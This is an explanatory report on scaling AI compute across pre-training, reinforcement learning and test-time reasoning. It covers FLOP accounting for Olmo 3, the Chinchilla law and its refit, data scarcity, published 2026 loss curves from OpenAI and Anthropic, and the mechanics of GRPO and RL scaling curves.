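# Pre-training, post-training and test-time compute: how three ways of scaling AI trade off, and whether new methods are needed

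## The three places where a language model's compute is spent

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that reads text and predicts what comes next, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The predictions depend on the model's parameters (or weights), the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Building and running a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, usually called "compute". Engineers count it in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers.

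Developers can spend compute in three places. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text and code. Post-training is all the training after that, and today it is mainly reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure makes successful behaviour more likely. Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is what the trained model uses to answer a question or do a task. It grows when the model reasons for longer or makes several attempts.

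### One model, from raw text to an answer

The leading companies keep most details of their training secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, publishes them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage in the making of the institute's Olmo 3 models. The largest one that reasons before answering, Olmo 3 Think 32B, has 32 billion parameters.

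During pre-training, the model processed 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. At each position it assigned a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusted the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Two shorter stages of the same kind followed, the first on text rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and the second on long documents. The result was a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably respond to a question with an answer.

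Supervised fine-tuning deals with that. The developers trained the base model on about 2.25 million examples, each pairing a request with a good response that included a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Other organisations' models had written most of these responses. The model still learned by predicting tokens, and the result was a model that works through a problem in writing before answering. In the next step, called preference tuning, the developers trained it on 200,000 pairs of responses to favour the better one in each pair.

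For reinforcement learning (RL), the team supplied roughly 100,000 prompts and no responses to imitate. The model made several attempts, or rollouts, at each prompt. In mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and in coding, it ran tests. This is called RL with verifiable rewards. For open-ended conversation, where no program can check the result, another language model graded the rollouts. Training then made the tokens in better-than-average rollouts more probable and the tokens in worse ones less probable. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model scored 66.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 70.7% after preference tuning and 72.5% after RL. The team then continued RL for another 21 days, and the score rose to 78.1%.

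After that, the parameters stay fixed. When a user asks a question, the model writes a chain of thought that may run to thousands of tokens, then gives an answer.

### Counting the arithmetic

A model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP to process or generate a token, because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass to this forward pass to work out how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, because it needs separate calculations for the weights and for their inputs (*CWM*, 2025). Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for D tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used both the 2N and 6N estimates.

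The rules are approximate because they leave out most of the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. That compute is small for short texts but grows with length. Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for these N counts only the parameters in use. The rules can still be applied to each stage separately. *mSFT* (2026) applied them to Olmo 3's predecessor, counting 6N per token for fine-tuning and for the learning step of RL, and 2N per token for writing the rollouts.

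Pre-training Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 32 billion parameters × 5.5 trillion tokens). *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that in RL the model learned from about 18.7 billion tokens of rollouts. The average rollout was more than 10,000 tokens long, so a 10,000-token answer is a fair example of use.

| Where the compute goes | Tokens | Rule | FLOP |
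|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.5 trillion | 6N per token | 1.06 × 10²⁴ |
| RL: writing the rollouts | 18.7 billion | 2N per token | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| RL: learning from them | 18.7 billion | 6N per token | 3.6 × 10²¹ |
| One long answer | 10,000 | 2N per token | 6.4 × 10¹⁴ |

By this count RL took less than half a per cent as much compute as pre-training. The figure is somewhat too low, since the procedure discards rollouts from which the model can learn nothing (if all the attempts at a prompt earn the same reward, none of them is better than average). Counting FLOP rather than chip time distorts the comparison more. Preference tuning and RL together took about 97,000 chip-hours, nearly 9% of the 1.12 million used for everything before them. A model has to write a rollout one token at a time, which uses a chip's capacity for arithmetic poorly, and Morrison and colleagues found that the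 chips that do the learning were idle about three quarters of the time while they waited for rollouts. So although FLOP measure well how much calculation a method needs, they don't reliably indicate what it will cost. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, similarly distinguishes "logical compute", the quantity in the formulas, from the practical burden of carrying it out.

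The table also combines one-time and recurring uses of compute. The developer runs pre-training and RL once, however many people use the model afterwards, but every use requires test-time compute. One long answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but about 1.7 billion such answers take as much as pre-training, and a popular service can reach that number quickly.

Training decisions also affect how much compute a model needs when it is used. Doubling a model's parameters doubles the compute it needs per token, while training it on twice as many tokens adds nothing to that amount. The Chinchilla law, a rule for dividing a training budget between parameters and tokens, covers only training compute. RL can also increase the compute needed in use if it trains the model to write longer chains of thought.

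The one-off compute for training is also larger than 6ND suggests, because the formula covers only the final run. According to Morrison and colleagues, experiments, failed runs and tuning took 82% of the chip time used for the Olmo 3 family.

### Measuring what the compute buys

The usual measure for pre-training is log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If each word is one token, a model that has read "I" might give "really" a probability of 1/2, then "like" 1/4 and "chocolate" 1/8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, 1.39, is the model's log-perplexity on the sentence. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would score zero. If a better model gave "chocolate" a probability of 1/4, its log-perplexity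 would be 1.16. Researchers also call this quantity the pre-training loss, since pre-training works to reduce it.

Small differences on this scale can matter a great deal. OpenAI recently published the log-perplexity of its base models on a fixed set of code. According to the summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Nobody could have predicted the mathematical results from these numbers.

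Log-perplexity scores are comparable only on the same text, split into tokens the same way. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises this problem and a more basic one, that log-perplexity measures only pre-training and so misses whatever RL and longer reasoning add.

For those, researchers count solved problems. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct. To estimate it they often run each problem many times and take the average, as Ettinger and colleagues did with 32 attempts at every AIME question. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

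pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

so a model that succeeds one time in ten has a pass@10 of 65%.

Two models with the same average score can benefit very differently from extra attempts. For example, two models could each have a pass@1 of 10% on a test of 100 problems. If one solves every problem a tenth of the time, its pass@10 is 65%. If the other always solves the same ten problems and never solves the rest, its pass@10 is still 10%, and extra attempts don't help it. A high pass@k is also of little practical use unless something can pick out the correct attempt. A proof checker or a good set of software tests can do this, but there may be no such check for a legal opinion or a business plan.

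### Why the charts use logarithms

Wolfe's *Scaling Laws for LLMs* describes a scaling law as an equation for how a model's loss falls as some quantity, such as training compute, increases. Charts of these laws nearly always put compute on a logarithmic axis, where every tenfold increase takes up the same width, partly because a linear axis would crowd the smaller models together. For example, Ettinger and colleagues compared models whose training compute ran from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP. On a linear axis one metre long, a model at 10²² would sit one millimetre from the left edge, with all the smaller ones squeezed into that millimetre.

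The other reason is that multiplying compute by ten often brings a roughly similar gain for small and large models, whereas adding a fixed amount helps a small model a lot and a large one hardly at all. A straight line on such a chart means that each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain.

Each equal step up the line multiplies the cost. Suppose a model scores 50 on some test after a $1 million training run, and each tenfold increase in spending adds five points. A score of 55 then costs $10 million, 60 costs $100 million and 65 costs $1 billion. If the extra compute is used at test time instead, the increase applies to every answer. Going from 10,000 tokens of reasoning to 100,000 makes each answer ten times as expensive, and usually slower.

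The spending may still be justified. Chips get cheaper and methods more efficient, so a tenfold increase in compute need not cost ten times as much for long. Test scores also don't measure a model's value, and going from 60 to 65 may make it good enough to do a job unsupervised. The straight line describes only the measured range, and it has to flatten eventually because a score cannot exceed 100%.

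### From one kind of scaling to three

For years scaling meant pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. OpenAI never disclosed the size of GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and led the research group Epoch AI's capability index for about a year. Post-training existed throughout this period but took only a minor share of training compute, according to *A Survey of Post-Training Scaling in Large Language Models* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In September 2024 OpenAI presented o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with charts showing that its accuracy rose with both training and test-time compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, whose recipe put large-scale RL at the centre of post-training, according to *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026).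 By 2026 developers were scaling all three at once. Lambert reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute fell from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share of post-training and RL rose from 5% to 55%, proportions very different from Olmo 3's. Attempts at tasks have also become long. In one Microsoft AI training run that Lambert describes, the median software-engineering rollout lasted 93 minutes. Pre-training is still improving, even as its share of compute shrinks. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

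A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to decide how to divide it among the three places, and the best split depends on how well compute spent in one can substitute for compute spent in another. The larger question is whether more compute in all three will be enough to produce much more capable AI, or whether that will take new algorithmic ideas.

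## Pre-training: what more compute and better data buy

### The Chinchilla formula

A developer with more compute for pre-training can build a larger model, train on more text, or do some of each. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, a laboratory that Google's parent company owns, trained more than 400 models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters to find the best mixture. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to the results. People call it the Chinchilla law, after the model the team went on to build:

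L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss after pre-training, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since nobody can know every next word in advance. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. Both shrink as N and D grow but never reach zero. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

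Those constants were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of about 240 training runs from a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.0, B = 2,085.4, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. They also pointed out that the original error margins were so narrow that DeepMind would have needed more than 600,000 training runs to justify them. With the published constants, the best use of Chinchilla's compute is a model of about 32 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens, compared with 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens with the corrected ones. The corrected result is close to the model DeepMind built using two other estimation methods.

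Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table applies the corrected formula to it and to three larger training runs.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | A/Nᵃ | B/Dᵇ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.974 |
| 10 times the compute, split evenly | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.0546 | 0.0493 | 1.921 |
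| 10 times the compute, all on parameters | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.0366 | 0.0752 | 1.929 |
| 100 times the compute, split evenly | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.886 |

The first tenfold increase, split evenly, lowers the loss by 0.053 and the next by only 0.035. But each tenfold increase removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss (the part above E).

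The even split follows from the formula. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so with a fixed budget a model that is 1% larger has to make do with about 1% less text. The larger size shrinks the parameter term by about a per cent of itself (0.35%), and the missing text increases the data term by about b per cent of itself (0.37%). The best split is the point where these two changes cancel out:

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

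Combined with the budget, this gives a best N that grows as compute to the power b/(a + b) and a best D that grows as compute to the power a/(a + b). With the corrected constants, the powers are 0.51 and 0.49. With ten times the compute, the best model therefore has about 3.3 times the parameters and trains on about 3.1 times the tokens, and the ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter.

This overturned the advice in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* to put most of any extra compute into model size. OpenAI had trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on only 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was also trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and trained with about the same compute, but it scored 67.5% on a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with Gopher's 60%.

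Developers no longer follow the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter either, because it ignores the cost of running the model after training. Olmo 3 Think 32B was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), frontier models are up to 100 times "overtrained" by Chinchilla's standard, because smaller models make both reinforcement learning and everyday use cheaper. The formula still describes the returns to pre-training well enough for planning, but its constants reflect one laboratory's text, tokens and methods as of 2022.

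### When text is scarce

If a developer runs out of text, D can't grow and the data term stops shrinking. According to the formula, even an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.892. The last run in the table has a lower loss with 700 billion parameters because it uses ten times as much text.

How soon this limit matters depends on how much text exists. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, and expected developers to use it all sometime between 2026 and 2032.

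One remedy is to train on the same text more than once. The Chinchilla formula takes every token to be new, so Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models, many of them on repeated text, and worked out how much the repeats were worth. They replaced D with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R the number of repeats after the first reading, and R* a constant of about 15.4. Four readings of a text are worth 3.7 times as much as one, so the first few repeats are nearly as good as new material. After that the value drops away, and even endless repetition is worth only about 16 times the original text. If the 221-billion-parameter model in the table had read Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens a little over three times instead of reading 4.4 trillion new ones, its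 loss would have been 1.922 instead of 1.921. Scarcity of text therefore costs little at first. It becomes serious when a developer wants to go up by another factor of a hundred or a thousand. (The team's largest models had about 9 billion parameters, so applying the formula to models this big is an extrapolation.)

Developers can also have models write new training text. The leading laboratories do this widely, but Patel and Han didn't test how far this synthetic data can extend a collection without making the model worse. They regard this as a crucial open question, because people aren't writing another internet's worth of text and selecting the best parts of a fixed collection can only help so much.

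### The supposed stall of 2024 and 2025

By late 2024 many people in the field had concluded that progress from pre-training was slowing. Reuters (2024) reported in *OpenAI and others seek new path to smarter AI as current methods hit limitations* that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. In a talk that December, Sutskever attributed this to a shortage of text, since compute keeps growing but there is only one internet.

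OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model yet and charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o. It scored about 37% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, up from GPT-4o's 9%, but few people dwelt on that gain. OpenAI's o3-mini, a much cheaper model trained to reason at length, scored 87%. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service within months.

However, loss figures that OpenAI has since published show that GPT-4.5 was a better predictor than GPT-4o. GPT-4o had a log-perplexity of 0.904 and GPT-4.5 one of 0.876, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The loss fell by 0.028 in nine months, about 1.7 times as fast as OpenAI's average from 2022 to early 2026.

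Still, the impression of a stall had some basis. Mowshowitz observes that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had the same loss, which suggests that the company kept the same base model, or nearly the same one, and improved what came after pre-training. Raschka argues that pre-training never plateaued and had merely become the boring part of the work. That is right about the method, but the two companies' main products showed little benefit from it for a couple of years.

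### The fall in loss during 2026

OpenAI's figures come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which the company published on 22 November. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict (or, equivalently, to compress) a great deal of data. On that view, the loss is the most important number to track. The disclosure covers 13 base models, which OpenAI tested on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, and an unreleased model reached 0.732.

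Cotra and Denain of METR, which evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the released models' loss figures by date. The lines meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple is uncertain because few of the models came after that date, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

Some of the pattern might come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many possible tokens, so it tends to split a text into fewer and longer pieces, each harder to guess. If it produced 5% fewer tokens on this code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to 0.859 in the old units. Some of the apparent standstill after GPT-4 would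 then disappear, and the later acceleration would look less abrupt. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the broader possibility that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out code set is small.

If the fall is real, the amount of compute, the algorithms, the data or some combination of them must have changed. Compute alone probably doesn't explain it, at least at Anthropic. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, finished in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵. By the Chinchilla exponents, five times the compute removes only about a quarter of the reducible loss. According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the growth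 in ability to better algorithms, but says compute still matters greatly because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. OpenAI has not said how much compute went into its recent models.

The improvements may have arrived in 2026 because AI systems have begun to speed up the research. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who said that many past improvements in training data are of a kind that automated researchers could find by filtering text in a new way, training a small model on it and checking whether the model does better. If he is right, pre-training should be among the first areas to benefit. The loss curve can't confirm that AI systems helped, because better algorithms and data would affect it in the same way whether people or AI systems found them.

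In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date is close to the bend in METR's chart. gw thinks OpenAI first solved its technical problems, then applied two years of accumulated ideas, and then used compute it had been unable to exploit before. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave enough time for this, because the largest training runs take an estimated three to four months. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly what happened, only that other explanations need to be more convincing.

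Anthropic's loss curve is a partial test, since a backlog at OpenAI should not affect another company. Kaplan (2026) published the curve on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in reply to Pachocki. Anthropic measures loss on different data and in different units from OpenAI, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared. 机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as turning sharply downward in 2026, but the figures it lists suggest a gentler change. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, has a loss of 0.237, and the company's best internal model had reached 0.225 by November 2026. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to that internal model, loss fell by about 0.031 a year, roughly three quarters faster than before. Even from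 April 2026 to the November internal model, the rate was only about 0.043 a year.

So progress in pre-training has quickened at both companies, but Anthropic shows nothing like a sevenfold acceleration. This suggests that gw's explanation accounts for a good part of OpenAI's jump, alongside a more general improvement. Over the next year, OpenAI's curve should flatten if the jump came from a backlog, as gw argues, but stay steep if research has become faster. Pachocki expects more progress. According to overfeed.news, the post mentions the possibility of a similar avalanche of advances as soon as 2027, and further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. At METR's recent rate, a released model would enter that range in the spring of 2027, but a nine-month trend is a weak basis for a forecast.

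### Returns per FLOP

None of these charts shows how much a given increase in compute improves a model, because their horizontal axis is the release date. Between one model and the next, a company may change the compute, the ratio of text to parameters, the architecture and the data all at once. It may also use its progress to make a model cheaper instead of better. OpenAI sold GPT-4o for a fraction of GPT-4's price, and if GPT-4o was a much smaller model with about the same loss, the chart would show that advance as a flat line. Raschka would like to see the same models plotted against training FLOP, which OpenAI hasn't published.

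The Chinchilla law can't fill the gap by converting loss back into compute. That requires knowing E, the loss of a perfect predictor, for OpenAI's code, and the answer is extremely sensitive to it. Assuming reducible loss shrinks with compute as it did for Chinchilla, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would be equivalent to about 7 times as much compute with unchanged methods if E were 0.4, about 40 times if E were 0.6, and more than 1,000 times if E were 0.7.

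To measure returns per FLOP, researchers have to vary either the compute or the recipe while holding the other fixed. Patel and Han did both on a small scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published method for building and training a model, from GPT-2's to Olmo 2's, and a public collection of text from the same year. They trained models on combinations of these methods and datasets, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. Because the training text varied, comparing losses on any one text would have been misleading, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

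Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved results as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and switching to the better models improved them as much as using 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, and their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. If they multiply, six years of progress was equivalent to about 44 times the compute, or a little under a doubling every year. The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The 2025 text came from the whole web, and its makers had trained a separate program to pick out the passages most likely to improve a model.

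These figures may not carry over to large models, as Patel and Han explain. Their biggest runs used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of Olmo 3 Think 32B, and experiments that small may overstate the gains from better data. A small model has limited capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a lot, whereas a large one can still learn what is useful from mediocre text. A developer who filters strictly for a large run also has to repeat the remaining text dozens of times, which gives worse results than using a larger collection of lower average quality. Small experiments probably understate the gains from better architectures, because much architecture research aims to make large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits.

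Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with invented numbers. "Mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only some of a model's parameters, might reduce the compute needed by 10% in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by 75% in a run of 10²⁵. Even for a single company, the estimated gain in efficiency depends on how it is measured. Suppose a company trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another, using newer methods, with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the 2026 model, the gain is about 3 times. But if the company tried the new methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the old ones might match that result with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5 times. An estimate of algorithmic progress therefore means little without the amount of compute at which it was measured.

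Evidence at a larger scale comes from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares the company's base models with leading ones whose parameters are public. It measures loss in bits per byte, which is the total surprise over a text divided by the text's length in bytes. Using bytes instead of tokens allows a fair comparison between models with different tokenizers. Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss on private code with about a fiftieth of the compute, for around $0.5 million. It then trained a model with ten times more compute, for about $4 million, and outperformed every open base model it tested. Magic estimates that a model that good would have cost over $100 million with DeepSeek's recipe.

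The size of the advantage varies a lot with the type of text. It was 120-fold over DeepSeek V4 Pro on computer science papers, 29-fold on physics papers and 21-fold on mathematics papers. Magic wants models that write software and do AI research, so it gave less weight in its training data to subjects such as local news and sport. Part of the gain therefore comes from specialisation, which would be worth less to a company that serves the general public. The rest came from tens of separate changes to the architecture, training procedure and data. Many changes that helped tiny models did not help big ones.

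Magic's four training runs also show what compute buys when the recipe stays the same.

| Magic's run (approximate FLOP) | Private code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.246 | 0.527 | 0.890 |
| 10²² | 0.222 | 0.463 | 0.770 |
| 10²³ | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |

All figures are in bits per byte, and lower is better. Every increase in compute helped on all three kinds of text. The last increase helped less than half as much as the one before, a sharper drop than expected from a Chinchilla-style curve. That could be an early sign of flattening, but four runs are too few to tell, and the labels are rough (the third run used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, half of GPT-3's compute). Either way, a tenfold increase in compute took Magic only from 0.202 to 0.194 on code, while its earlier improvements to the recipe had cut the compute it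 needed by a factor of about fifty.

### From lower loss to useful ability

A fall of 0.15 in log-perplexity is an average per token, so it compounds over a passage. A model with a loss of 0.76 assigns a typical 1,000-token piece of code e¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵, times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.91 does. That doesn't make it 10⁶⁵ times more useful, but working code requires a long series of correct choices, and a model that predicts each one a little better is much more likely to get them all right. Many tokens are also easy for any model, so a small change in the average can reflect large gains on the few that require understanding.

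How much this helps in practice has to be measured. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. 机器之心 lists the results for several OpenAI models next to their losses.

| Model | Log-perplexity of base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
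| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 make the fairest comparison, because neither reasons at length before answering. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower and scored ten points higher. Some of those points may come from improved post-training, but GPT-4.5 was substantially more capable than GPT-4o, even though it was considered a disappointment in 2025.

The other rows show why loss is a poor measure of a finished product. o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and it beats GPT-4.5 despite a higher loss. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. Loss is still useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, before the developer has decided what to do with it.

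Loss and capability have also improved at different rates over time. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's loss has been falling several times faster since early 2026 than before, but METR found no comparable acceleration in the capability scores of OpenAI's models. Part of the reason may be that the earlier scores were already rising quickly while the loss hardly moved. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical losses, so almost all of the difference between them must come from reinforcement learning and the longer reasoning it made possible.

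## Reinforcement learning after pre-training: how it works and how its returns grow

OpenAI has never published the method it used to train o1 and o3. The best-known open methods build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024.

### One step of GRPO

Suppose a model currently solves a particular mathematics problem about a quarter of the time. It writes a group of eight rollouts, which differ because it picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. A program then compares each final answer with the known correct one, and gives a reward of 1 to the two rollouts that got it right and 0 to the other six.

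The average reward is 0.25. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus this average, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure one of −0.25. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, which is 0.433:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

That makes +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure.

Finally, the training procedure adjusts the parameters. It makes every token in the two successful rollouts a little more probable and every token in the six failures a little less probable, in proportion to the advantage. The positive and negative advantages balance across the group (2 × 1.73 ≈ 6 × 0.58). The reward doesn't show where a failed rollout went wrong, so a sound piece of algebra in a failed attempt becomes less likely along with the mistake that followed it. The method still works because, over thousands of groups,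 sound steps appear more often in successes than in failures.

GRPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. For each token, it divides the token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote it. If a token in a successful rollout started at 20% and the limit is a ratio of 1.2, GRPO stops pushing the probability higher once it reaches 24%. Developers need this limit because they usually make several updates with rollouts from the same version of the model, and by the later updates the model has already changed.

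### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

If all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the task, however much compute the rollouts used.

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
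| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Even a solvable task is often useless for training if it is hard. When the model succeeds 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success at all. With 128 attempts the figure falls to 28%, but each group takes sixteen times as much compute. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on the company's first reasoning model built in-house, describes a compromise. The model first attempts a task 16 times, and the system drops the task unless between 5% and 80% of the attempts succeed. If the task is kept, the system runs a full group of 128 and uses it if the pass rate is between 10% and 80%.

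Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences in reward. Suppose all eight rollouts are correct, but four of them lose 0.01 of their reward for being slightly too long. The standard deviation is then 0.005, and the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four rollouts had succeeded and four had failed. Cursor, which makes a code editor and trains its own coding models, leaves out the division for this reason, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

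Length penalties are common, and they help determine how much test-time compute the finished model will use. Microsoft AI multiplied its penalty by the task's pass rate, so the model learned to be brief on easy problems and could reason at length on hard ones. It removed the penalty in the last stage of training.

### An S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed a counterpart to the Chinchilla law for RL:

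R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)ᴮ)

R(C) is the average pass@1 on a set of test problems after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate that training would approach with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain. B sets the steepness, with a larger B meaning that more of the gain comes in a narrow range around Cmid.

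Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling A is 60% and B is 1. It reaches 40% at Cmid, 56.4% with ten times as much compute and 59.6% with a hundred times as much. The formula assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of training tasks, so A isn't a limit on RL in general.

The experiments behind the formula took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Most of them trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems from a set of about 53,000. The team held back 1,000 of these from training and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. The team first tested changes to a GRPO-like method one at a time, in runs of up to about 4,000 GPU-hours. It then combined the best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

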